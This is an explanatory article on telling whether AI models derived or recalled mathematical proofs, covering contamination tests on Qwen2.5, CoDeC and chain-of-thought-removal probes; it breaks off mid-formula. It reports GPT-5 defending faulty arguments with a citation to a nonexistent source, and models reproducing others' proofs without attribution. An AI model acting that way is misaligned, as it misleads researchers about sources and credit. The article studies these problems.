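# Did the model derive the proof or recall it? Tests, token costs and expert checks for AI mathematics

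## What counts as deriving a proof, and why correctness does not settle it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Since 2025 the strongest models have produced correct mathematical proofs, including proofs of statements that human mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. What would show that a model did not copy such a proof?

Checking that a proof is correct does not show whether the model derived it or recalled it. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, and a second AI system translated the proofs into a language that a computer can check. But Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that some of these problems already had solutions in print. Number 397 in the online catalogue was a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical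 Olympiad. The model may have worked out the proof itself, or the contest solution may have been in its training data.

*Derivation* means producing a proof by working out its decisive steps, even if using known theorems and techniques. *Recall* means producing the proof, or its decisive steps, from a solution stored during training in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). *Retrieval* means finding an existing solution while the model runs, for instance by searching the web. The *provenance* of a proof is the record of where its ideas came from.

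### What a model stores, and what Lean certifies

Models read and write text in *tokens*, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. Nobody can look up a passage in the finished weights, though the model can reproduce some passages word for word. Each model also has a *knowledge cut-off*, a date after which nothing was added to its training data.

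Most recent models write a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning text that comes before the final answer. *Token cost* is the number of tokens a model generates on a problem, or their price. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports two obstacles to finding a derivation in the chain of thought, which looks like a mathematician's scratch paper. Several researchers doubt that the text reflects the computation behind the answer, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw text. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck later told the magazine that the company had released the chain of thought, but it had released a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

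Lean is a proof assistant, a program whose small core, the kernel, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. According to Lean's reference manual, this check establishes that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. For proofs from untrusted sources, the manual recommends a stricter tool that compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, runs the proof through several independently written kernels and confirms that it rests only on permitted axioms. Neither check uses the proof's author, date or source, so a proof typed in from a textbook passes just as a new one does.

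OpenAI's announcement of ten results in August 2026 shows the difference between evidence that a proof is correct and evidence that a model derived it. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs and states that its system generated the mathematical arguments. The Lean files released with the results support the claim of correctness, but the only evidence that the system generated the arguments is the company's own statement.

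### Four grades of borrowing

It helps to distinguish four ways a proof can depend on its sources: it can reproduce a text, restate a known solution in other words, take the decisive idea from a source, or combine standard tools in a new way.

Reproducing a text is the crudest form of recall and the easiest to catch. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines memorisation as near-exact replay of a token sequence the model has seen, which typically works only while the wording stays close to the original. It defines reasoning as a search in which both the next step and when to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. Either process can produce a correct final answer.

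A restated solution is harder to spot. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe a problem about n points and the lines joining every pair of them. A clique is a group of at least two points together with all the lines between them. A parity check picks out some of the lines and tests whether a clique contains an even number of them. The problem is to find the fewest parity checks needed so that every clique gives an odd number on at least one. Choosing the checks at random shows that about n are enough. GPT-5 first insisted that n were also necessary and gave a series of faulty arguments, one of which cited a nonexistent answer on a question-and-answer site. When challenged, it gave an elegant proof that at least n/2 (rounded down) are needed, using the Chevalley–Warning theorem, a classical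 result about polynomial equations. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction that meets this bound exactly, and believed they had settled a question they had been curious about for years. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his.

The two concluded that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without realising where it came from. That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Once the problem is written as a system of quadratic equations, the Chevalley–Warning theorem gives the bound in a few lines, so someone else could well find the same proof independently. On other attempts GPT-5 reached the quadratic formulation but drew a weaker conclusion from it, which does not look like the replay of a stored text, though it might be partial recall of one.

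Proofs that combine standard tools are at the other end. Most mathematicians count this as derivation because they do it themselves. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) notes that much good human mathematics consists of putting together existing knowledge and proof techniques. If using known tools disqualified a proof, very little of the published literature would count as derived. The prover still has to find which tools fit and in what order, and no source contained that. Such a proof may not be original in a stronger sense, however. First Proof is a test of AI systems on research problems. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of its organisers, said in Scientific American that they wanted problems that took some originality, not only a mash-up of standard techniques.

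Gowers's own experiment shows how one proof can mix the grades. Given a set of k whole numbers, one can form every sum of h of them, repeats allowed, and the number of distinct sums depends on the set. Gowers asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro how large the whole numbers must be for sets of k of them to realise every possible count. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already worked out the possible counts for large k, using sets built from the powers 1, m, m², m³ and so on. Powers grow fast, so his method gave a bound exponential in k. ChatGPT replaced the powers with numbers u₁, u₂, …, uᵣ that have no coincidences among their short sums, together with their multiples mu₁, mu₂, …, muᵣ. The new sets keep enough of the relations that mattered in Rajagopal's sets (m copies of one element add up to another element), but their members are only polynomial in size, which gives a bound polynomial in k.

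Rajagopal examined the result and judged that this idea was, as far as he could tell, completely original, and that the rest of the proof was very similar to his own. He had written the paper that the framework came from, so he could identify the decisive idea as one that apparently did not come from it. On an easier problem in the same session, ChatGPT improved an older argument. Gowers wondered whether it had done so by first unravelling that argument, but he thought this was very hard to determine.

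A borrowed decisive idea is the hardest thing on this scale to detect. Copied text has matching words, and a restated solution answers the same question as its source, so a literature search may find it. But an idea can come from a paper on another problem, in another notation, and everything the model built around it may be new. Only a reader who knows both pieces of work is likely to notice. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that one of OpenAI's ten results, on packing balls in spaces of very many dimensions, depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller and a collaborator. Miller accuses the company of plagiarism. A second result, the construction of a group that simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way, joins ideas from two papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper,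 called that result "creative and at the same time elementary". An argument from 2016 is still credited to particular people, unlike a result as widely shared as the Chevalley–Warning theorem, but it is not obvious where the line between OpenAI's two cases runs.

The grade can also change as more people read the proof. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) writes that experts are often amazed at first, then see on closer inspection that the approach was not all that novel. A mathematician commenting in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) likewise objected that the AI's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature.

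### How a solution can reach a model

The most discussed route is the training data. *Contamination* is the presence of test problems, their solutions or close copies in that data. The research organisation Epoch AI has described it even for problems that were supposedly open. Nwadike and colleagues add a milder form, in which the model has seen many problems of the same type but never the one on the test. A model that has seen three school-level word problems may have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand it may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern. One response is to test on a *variant*, a version of a known problem changed so that a memorised solution no longer fits its wording or content.

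Search at run time lets a proof draw on a paper that was never in the training data. The model writes a search command, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model continues from there. Such retrieval often involves some reasoning. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes an Erdős problem on graphs that contain large sets of mutually unconnected points, for which the model found a paper about a slightly different question. That paper showed how to keep nearly all the points and split them into two groups with no connections inside either group. GPT-5 added the missing remark that the larger group is the set the problem asks for. Switching search off prevents this kind of retrieval, but the model can still recall material from its training data.

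Mathematicians also paste unfinished arguments into chat services and circulate unpublished manuscripts. If such a draft found its way into training data, or to the people who write the prompts, it would be a *leak*, meaning a route by which a solution or key idea not meant to be available reaches the model or those prompting it. After OpenAI's August release, according to Liu, some specialists suspected that the model's central ideas might trace back to their own unpublished work. The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 also concerns unpublished drafts. A literature search cannot detect this kind of leak, because there is no published source to find.

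Finally, a human can supply the idea for a proof in the prompt. Liu reports a comparison using Pharos, a system in which a group of AI agents works on one problem. Given only the problem, a criterion for when a geometric object contains certain curves, Pharos found a proof in 19 hours and 57 minutes. With expert hints at the start, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes. Because the proofs were the same, a reader who has only the proof can't tell how much of it a human supplied. Google's and OpenAI's systems solved more of the First Proof problems than members of the public had managed with AI. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* listed undisclosed input from human mathematicians as one possible explanation, along with better unreleased models. Google's team said that its own run had involved no human intervention.

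### Mossel's two accounts

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Elchanan Mossel (2026) contrasts two accounts of LLMs. In one, a model synthesizes a vast body of human work and reasons from it to new results. In the other, it retrieves other people's work, recombines it and presents it as its own, which in science amounts to plagiarism. Which account a lemma supports depends on whether somebody can point to a near-duplicate in the training data, but outsiders cannot search that data for the major commercial models.

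Mossel also describes how a false claim of novelty can arise without anyone lying. Models usually avoid announcing a discovery. A user asks whether a result is known, the model replies that its search did not find the result, and the user then declares it new.

Mossel argues from this that claims of machine reasoning currently fail Karl Popper's test for a scientific statement, which is that some observation could refute it. Nobody outside the company that trained a model can check whether a result was in the training data. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat a run. Without the full transcript, a reader cannot separate the model's contribution from the user's, and without the failed attempts, the successes look better than they should. Mossel therefore asks for four things to be public for any discovery credited to an AI system: the training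 code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the complete log of prompts and responses. The log is the easiest to provide, and the data is probably the most important. He makes an exception for IBM's Granite models because IBM has released their data, training procedure and weights.

OpenAI's August release falls well short of this standard. Willison (2026) noted that it included Lean proofs, a paper and a model-written reconstruction of how each proof was developed, which drew on unpublished reasoning traces. OpenAI did not release the prompts or say how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without getting a result.

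Mossel is right that we can tell very little about the origin of a lone proof from a closed model without a transcript. The stronger claim, that present secrecy makes the question unanswerable, seems to go too far. A near-duplicate in the training data would show that the model could have recalled the proof, but it might still have derived it. An empty search would not prove derivation either, because, as Mossel concedes, the solution might be there in another language or formulation. Full disclosure would therefore be of limited help, especially with borrowed ideas. Some tests need no disclosure, such as Mossel's suggestion to compare how models do on old knowledge and on results newer than their training.

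A model may also do something between deriving a proof and recalling it. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that these models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. If he is right, the useful question is how much of a given proof the model derived and how much it recalled.

### How far a piece of evidence should move the odds

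Most evidence about provenance is partial. The write-up *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a typical case: a volunteer with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found nothing, and the text grants that no search can prove there isn't one. A failed search by a skilled searcher still counts for something. How much it counts for is a matter of probability:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

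The prior odds are the odds of recall against derivation before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under recall than under derivation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an odd choice of notation also found in an older paper appears in 80% of recalled proofs and 20% of derived ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4. Someone who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1 in favour of recall, a probability of 80%, while someone who started at 1 to 9 in favour of recall should move only to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If the notation is absent, the ratio is 20/80, and even odds become 4 to 1 against recall.

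Now suppose the sign is a fluent, textbook-like style that appears in 90% of recalled proofs and 90% of derived ones. The ratio is 1, so the style doesn't change the odds. A pass from Lean is the same kind of evidence, because correct formal proofs pass whether they were recalled or derived.

The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) offers a rough guide to the prior. It tallies a community register of AI work on the Erdős problems. Of the entries where humans contributed little and nobody knew of comparable literature beforehand, searchers later found some for about three in ten. This share is not the rate of recall, because a model can derive a result that others have already published, and searchers will have missed some earlier solutions. Still, the fact that nobody knew of a solution is a weak reason to start out confident that the model derived its proof.

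The likelihood ratios for separate signs can be multiplied only if the signs are independent of each other. If a proof shares its notation and the order of its lemmas with an older paper, that may be a single coincidence. The length of the proof also matters. In the clique problem, the match with Alon's proof would be strong evidence of recall if the proof ran to twenty pages of arbitrary choices, because an independent derivation would almost never agree with it throughout. The proof is actually a few lines resting on one natural theorem, so the ratio is much closer to 1.

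The hard part is finding the two percentages. They have to come from cases where the origin is already clear, such as texts that researchers have located in an open model's training data, or problems whose solutions had never been shared. A famous proof can't be used if its origin is disputed.

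## Qwen2.5 and the half-shown problem: testing whether a model knows the text

Benchmarks of short-answer problems come close to providing cases where we know whether a model recalled or derived its answer. Some of the problems were online for years before a given model was trained, and others appeared only afterwards, so researchers can compare how the model behaves on each group. One of the clearest comparisons of this kind began as an attempt to explain a strange training result.

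Qwen2.5 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. Researchers often use reinforcement learning to make such models better at mathematics. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each solution with the right final answer and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more probable. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues instead assigned the rewards at random, regardless of which answers were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with about 7 billion weights and extra training in mathematics, still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). With random rewards, Meta's Llama models improved little or got worse.

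Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment and found that even rewarding the model's most common wrong answer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They considered two explanations. Qwen might be so strong at mathematics that even noisy training brings out its ability, or MATH-500 might have been in its training data, so that the extra training only helped it recall the answers.

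### Showing the first 60% of a problem

To look for contamination, Wu and colleagues cut each problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and had the model continue the text. The prompt had no chat formatting, and the model always output its most probable next token. They counted how often the model reproduced the missing part of the problem exactly, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer to the full problem.

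One MATH-500 problem asks, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" Wu and colleagues gave the models only the words before 2²⁴. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose version, supplied the rest of the question word for word and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors, and answered that. The opening words contain no hint of 2²⁴, so Qwen can't have worked out the rest of the question from them.

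Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%, and Llama's were 0% and 1%.

The exact completions are much better evidence than the answers. Llama3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of MATH-500 correctly when it saw the whole problem, so we can't infer anything about its memory from its 2.4% on partial problems. The instruction-tuned version of Llama3.1-8B is a fairer comparison. It correctly answered 43.6% of the problems when shown in full and 15.0% when shown only the first 60% of each, keeping about a third of its score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 72.2% to 53.6%, keeping about three quarters. The LiveMathBench answers have the same weakness, because Qwen solved only 7% of those problems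 when it saw them in full.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) allows a closer comparison between old and new problems, because its format stays the same from year to year and Qwen2.5 came out between the 2024 and 2025 exams. Over sixteen attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% on the full 2024 problems and 14.2% when it saw only the first 40% of each. On the 2025 problems, it averaged 6.9% with the full text and zero with the first 40%. A model that works from the text it is given should do much worse when more than half of that text is missing, as it did on the 2025 exam. With only 30 problems a year, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the two years is hard to explain without contamination.

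These rates give a rough likelihood ratio for whether a particular problem was in the training data. Suppose a model completes 54.6% of the problems it has seen, and 3.8% of unseen ones by luck. An exact completion is then about 14 times more probable if the problem was in the training data. A failed completion has a ratio of 45.4/96.2, or about 0.47, so it only halves the odds that the model has seen the problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, which completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems, the ratio for a failure is about 0.82, which is almost no evidence.

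Training a model for chat also seems to hide memorized text. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base, from Alibaba's next generation, completed 43.6% of them, while the chat version completed 7.4%. The chat version was trained from the base model, so it was probably exposed to the benchmark too. A chat model's failure to complete the problems is therefore weak evidence that its training data was clean.

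A successful completion shows that the model stored the problem, but it may not have stored the solution. It could recall the rest of the question and then solve it as it would any other. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had rebuilt 54.6% of the problems and solved those at its usual rate of 72.2%, it would have answered about 39% correctly. It actually answered 53.6% correctly, so it might have stored some answers too. But the problems it remembered may have been easier than average, and the count of exact completions leaves out problems that it rebuilt with trivial changes in wording.

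Wu and colleagues also note that the working in Qwen's continuations was coherent and sometimes included valid Python code, which nobody ran. They suggest from this that the training data contained the problems together with detailed solutions. They may be right, but Shao and colleagues had already noticed that Qwen tends to write code-like solutions, so the style of the working is only weak evidence of recall.

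### RandomCalculation, a test set that nobody could have stored

If contamination explained the gains from random rewards, the gains should disappear on problems that were certainly not in the training data. Wu and colleagues wrote a program to generate such problems and called the result RandomCalculation. The program starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It joins these at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division into expressions of 1 to 20 steps, with 1,000 problems of each length. A five-step example is

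$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2,$$

which comes to about 8586.0004.

A model almost never gets every decimal of such an answer right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would rarely reward anything. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula subtracts up to half a point each for the absolute error and the error relative to the size of the answer.

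Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on the other 300, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and overtook the untrained model's best of sixteen attempts. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers produced small, unstable gains on five steps that faded on ten. When the rewards were reversed, so that correct answers earned the least, performance collapsed. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never overtook its own untrained best of sixteen, even with correct rewards. Qwen seems better at arithmetic than Llama, but that was not enough to make random rewards work here.

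Wu and colleagues explain the effect of random rewards on MATH-500 by a limit in the training algorithm, which stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by a set proportion, such as 20%. A token with probability 0.5 reaches this limit at 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the limit never stops it from rising. Qwen already gave high probabilities to the numbers in the MATH-500 answers, and on this account, training with random rewards raised them further.

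The account is disputed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this bias is too small to teach a model anything useful, and found similar gains from random rewards in Llama models. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used OLMo, a family of models whose intermediate training stages are public. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards raised one such stage's score from 13.5% by an average of 13.7 points over sixteen runs, and the best run reached 57%. They then replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best run from a slightly later stage, the score still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. There was no question for the model to recall, so in this case the training must have brought out some general ability.

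Prompt formatting is another explanation for part of the gain. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with chat formatting around the problem and 72.2% without it. The 21.6-point difference is almost exactly what random rewards later added. Wu and colleagues accept that much of the apparent improvement came from the model getting used to the format.

RandomCalculation doesn't rule out the strong-ability explanation as firmly as Wu and colleagues claim, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in many ways besides being new. *Checking the Checkers* treats the whole question as open. The completion test shows that Qwen2.5 had stored much of the text of MATH-500, and that result holds regardless of what random rewards do.

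### CoDeC: do more examples help?

The completion test catches only text that a model will reproduce word for word. Contamination Detection via Context, or CoDeC, looks for a fainter trace. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start by measuring the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text x from a dataset. They then put another text from the same dataset in front of x, as context, and measure x again:

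$$\Delta(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{context}) - \log p(x)$$

Both terms are averages per token, and computing them doesn't require the model to write anything. The contamination score is the share of texts for which Δ is negative, meaning that the extra example made the model less confident.

An example usually helps a model predict text it hasn't trained on, because it shows what sort of text is coming. Zawalski and colleagues put a school word problem about tickets to a ball game in front of one about pupils in a class. The sentences were similar, and the small model Pythia-1.4B, which had not trained on this dataset, became more confident about most of the tokens. If a model has trained on a dataset, it has already learned the style and vocabulary, so an example adds little. The example can even lower its confidence, because the model has closely fitted the stored sequence and unfamiliar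 text in front of it disrupts that fit. Pythia had trained on physics abstracts, and putting one abstract in front of another lowered its confidence in nearly every token. This explanation is partly intuition, but Zawalski and colleagues support it by showing that further training on a dataset changes confidence in a similar way.

The researchers tested the method on thirteen models with public training data. A dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one in 99.9% of comparisons. The simplest alternative, which measures only how well the model predicts the text, did so in 75.7%. The researchers regard scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores from 60% to 80% as ambiguous, and scores below 60% as generally no evidence.

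Alibaba's documentation provides a further check. The company deliberately trained Qwen2.5 on the training portion of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and removed training questions that overlapped heavily with the test portion. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 99% on the training portion and 24% on the test portion.

The method's scores can also be badly misleading. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scored over 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat had left it poor at predicting ordinary text. Very varied datasets can score up to 60% without contamination, since a random example from them is little help. A high score doesn't prove that a model trained on the dataset itself, because training on paraphrases or closely related material also raises the score.

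*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, October 2026) applied CoDeC to four small models on GSM8K and on MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from. It used Pythia-1.4B for comparison because that model's training data is older than both benchmarks.

| Model | CoDeC score on MATH (%) | CoDeC score on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 70.8 | 78.1 |
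| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.2 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 28.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B (comparison) | 14.9 | 1.3 |

Only Falcon3 reaches even the ambiguous range by Zawalski and colleagues' thresholds. Senatorov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all four models had seen part of both benchmarks, because each scored well above Pythia. Zawalski and colleagues rightly recommend comparing models on the same dataset, but newer models have probably trained on far more school and competition mathematics than Pythia did, and this alone could raise their scores.

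Senatorov and colleagues then made what they call a minimal change to GSM8K. They kept the stories and numbers but gave the four arithmetic operations new meanings, so that a + b might mean a + b − 2, and they put the new definitions in the prompt. Every model's score fell to 0.0%. They take this to confirm that the original scores came from memorised wording.

That conclusion seems premature, because the stories hadn't changed, so the difference must come from the text that Senatorov and colleagues added or rewrote. If every problem comes with a similar block of definitions, seeing one problem makes the form of the next easy to predict, and the model's confidence rises whether or not it remembers the story. Zawalski and colleagues had already found that adding labels to texts lowers the score even for data the model trained on.

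A further result suggests that the dataset's contamination score of zero is misleading. Senatorov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write its calculation as a small program and then state an answer. Under the new definitions, the program gave the correct result 44.3% of the time, but the stated answer was correct only 0.2% of the time. 42.0% of the stated answers still matched those in the original GSM8K. The model may have recalled them, as Senatorov and colleagues believe, or it may have ignored the new definitions and done ordinary arithmetic.

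### What the tests need, and why proofs are harder

The completion test needs only a model's outputs, as long as the model will continue a fragment of text. Many commercial services accept only chat messages, which weakens the test. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2% of them with chat formatting, compared with 53.6% without it. CoDeC needs the probability of each token in a text that the tester supplies. A tester could estimate these probabilities from repeated outputs, but the scores would be noisier. Anyone can give a model RandomCalculation problems, but the training experiments need the model's weights. None of the tests needs the training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later training can weaken the signals that contamination detectors rely on.

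For disputed proofs, outsiders usually have only the model's outputs, and the model is usually one trained for chat. Better access would not solve the main problem, because researchers designed these tests for sets of short questions with a single correct answer. CoDeC needs about a hundred texts for a stable score, and a disputed proof is one text. A tester could cut a published paper into pieces and score those, but a high score would show only that the model knew the paper or something close to it, not that the disputed proof came from it.

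A close match on a half-shown proof is also usually weaker evidence that the model has seen the text than a close match on a half-shown MATH-500 question. The first half of a proof often determines what has to come next, as the quadratic equations do in the clique problem, whereas nothing in the opening words of the MATH-500 problem leads to 2²⁴.

A failed match would be even weaker evidence, since a model can restate a known argument in words that match no source. Zawalski and colleagues scored the questions and the written solutions of MATH-500 separately. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% on the questions and 14% on the solutions, about the same as Pythia's 12%. The scores can't show whether the solutions were never in its training data or whether it learned the methods from other write-ups, and for a proof, the solution matters. Tests that don't depend on wording, such as taking away the model's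 chain of thought or changing the problem, are more likely to detect a proof that a model recalled in new words.

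## Removing the reasoning to see whether the answer survives

A model that has stored the answer to a problem shouldn't need to work it out, so it should still answer correctly without its chain of thought, even when the question is reworded. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test for contamination called the zero chain-of-thought probe.

### The probe and its renumbered twins

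If a model's weights are public, the tester can begin its reply with "The final answer is:" and an open answer box, so the model has to write the answer next. OpenAI doesn't let users begin its GPT models' replies, so the tester instead instructs the model to give only the answer. GPT-4o followed this instruction on about 94% of the MATH-500 questions, and GPT-5.1 on about 99%.

A correct answer could still come from quick calculation, so Lan and colleagues gave every question a twin with new wording and new numbers of similar size. In one original, Jack has six books in a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so each book averages 160 pages. In the twin, Emily has five notebooks in a stack 15 inches high, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. A model that calculates should do about equally well on both, but remembering "160" would not help it answer the twin. One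 language model wrote the twins and two others checked them. Human raters then reviewed 100 twins from GSM8K and 100 from MATH. In each set, they found 99 correct and judged at least 93 to be as hard as the originals.

Lan and colleagues tried the probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, two models trained on the training portions of GSM8K and MATH. For comparison they used GSM1K, a set of school problems that came out after both models were trained. They also tested paraphrases that kept the original numbers. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly without reasoning.

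| Model and questions | Original (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Renumbered twin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH (trained on) | 49.3 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH (trained on) | 37.3 | 30.0 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K (trained on) | 29.7 | 27.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (new) | 23.3 | – | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K (new) | 16.0 | – | 18.3 |

The probe improves on the completion test mainly in its results on paraphrased questions. When Lan and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each MATH question and allowed sixteen attempts, it correctly answered 38.6% of the originals but only 19.1% of the paraphrases. With the probe, more than half of the models' advantage on familiar questions remained after paraphrasing.

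The model's advantage on the paraphrased questions disappears when it can reason. With a full chain of thought, Qwen2.5-Math answered 94.6% of the paraphrased GSM8K questions and 96.2% of the twins, compared with 42.3% and 33.2% without one.

People who write problems may choose numbers that work out neatly, so the twins may need harder mental arithmetic. The GSM1K results count against this for school problems. For harder problems, Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on paraphrases of half of Omni-MATH, a competition benchmark. The probe gave a strong signal on that half and almost none on the other.

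### What the Contamination Confidence score measures

Lan and colleagues convert the gap between originals and twins into a score. They first calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model had no advantage on the originals. They then compute

$$B=\frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}\ \text{ for } p<\tfrac{1}{e}, \qquad B=1\ \text{ otherwise}, \qquad C=\frac{B}{B+1}.$$

Here e is about 2.718, and B is an upper limit on the likelihood ratio in favour of contamination. C, the Contamination Confidence, is the probability of contamination if we start at even odds and treat B as the actual likelihood ratio. A p-value of 0.01 gives B ≈ 8 and C ≈ 0.89. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 9 would reach at most 8 to 9, or a probability of about 47%.

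C can't fall below 0.5, so it can never be evidence that a model is uncontaminated. It also depends heavily on the number of questions. In one experiment, a model answered 28% of the originals and 18% of the twins. With 50 questions, that gap gave a C of 0.578, and with 100 questions it gave 0.794. The size of the gap is a better guide to how severe the contamination is, although Lan and colleagues present C as a measure of severity.

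The probe can measure something other than accuracy. A tester can check whether the forced answer matches the one the model gives after reasoning, which does not require knowing the correct answer. A tester with access to token probabilities can instead measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The choice of measurement can change the result. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math correctly answered 34.0% of the originals and 32.4% of the twins, for a score of only 0.520, even though the completion test had found extensive contamination there. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.330 on the originals and 0.256 on the twins, for a score above 0.998.

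Outsiders can usually see only a commercial model's answers. Measured from answers alone, GPT-4o scored 0.984 on MATH-500 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.549. Lan and colleagues are right not to draw a conclusion about GPT-5.1's training data, because the same measurement had missed Qwen2.5-Math.

### Latent reasoning

Qwen2.5-Math got more than a fifth of the GSM1K questions right with no written steps, even though it had never seen them. This suggests latent reasoning, the main alternative to recall. A model processes each token through many layers of calculation, and it may work out an answer there without writing anything down.

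*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports a cleaner test, which used randomly generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations so that the models had no answers to recall. When they had to answer immediately, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 46.8% right and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 53.2%. When the prompt stated each problem ten times, they got 59.8% and 68.3%. On fairly easy competition problems, putting the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Those numbers contain no information about the problem, so the model presumably used the extra tokens to calculate.

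A single correct answer given without reasoning is therefore weak evidence of recall. If the twins stand in for questions Qwen2.5-Math hasn't seen, a correct answer on MATH is only about 1.6 times (49.3/31.3) as likely for a question from the training data as for an unseen one. For a wrong answer, the ratio is about 0.74. An exact completion in the half-shown test had a ratio of about 14. The probe gets its power from combining results across hundreds of questions.

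The ratio should be higher for hard problems, because a model is less likely to solve them internally. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured how quickly latent reasoning fades. They used three models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, which DeepSeek had built on Qwen2.5. The problems were 250 school word problems and the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025, all in eleven languages. They cut each chain of thought at regular intervals and made the model give a number immediately. For each cut they recorded a(r), the accuracy with a fraction r of the reasoning in view, and g(r), the share of the correctly solved problems whose answer had already appeared in that text. Their latent reasoning score is

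$$\int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1-g(r)\bigr)\,dr,$$

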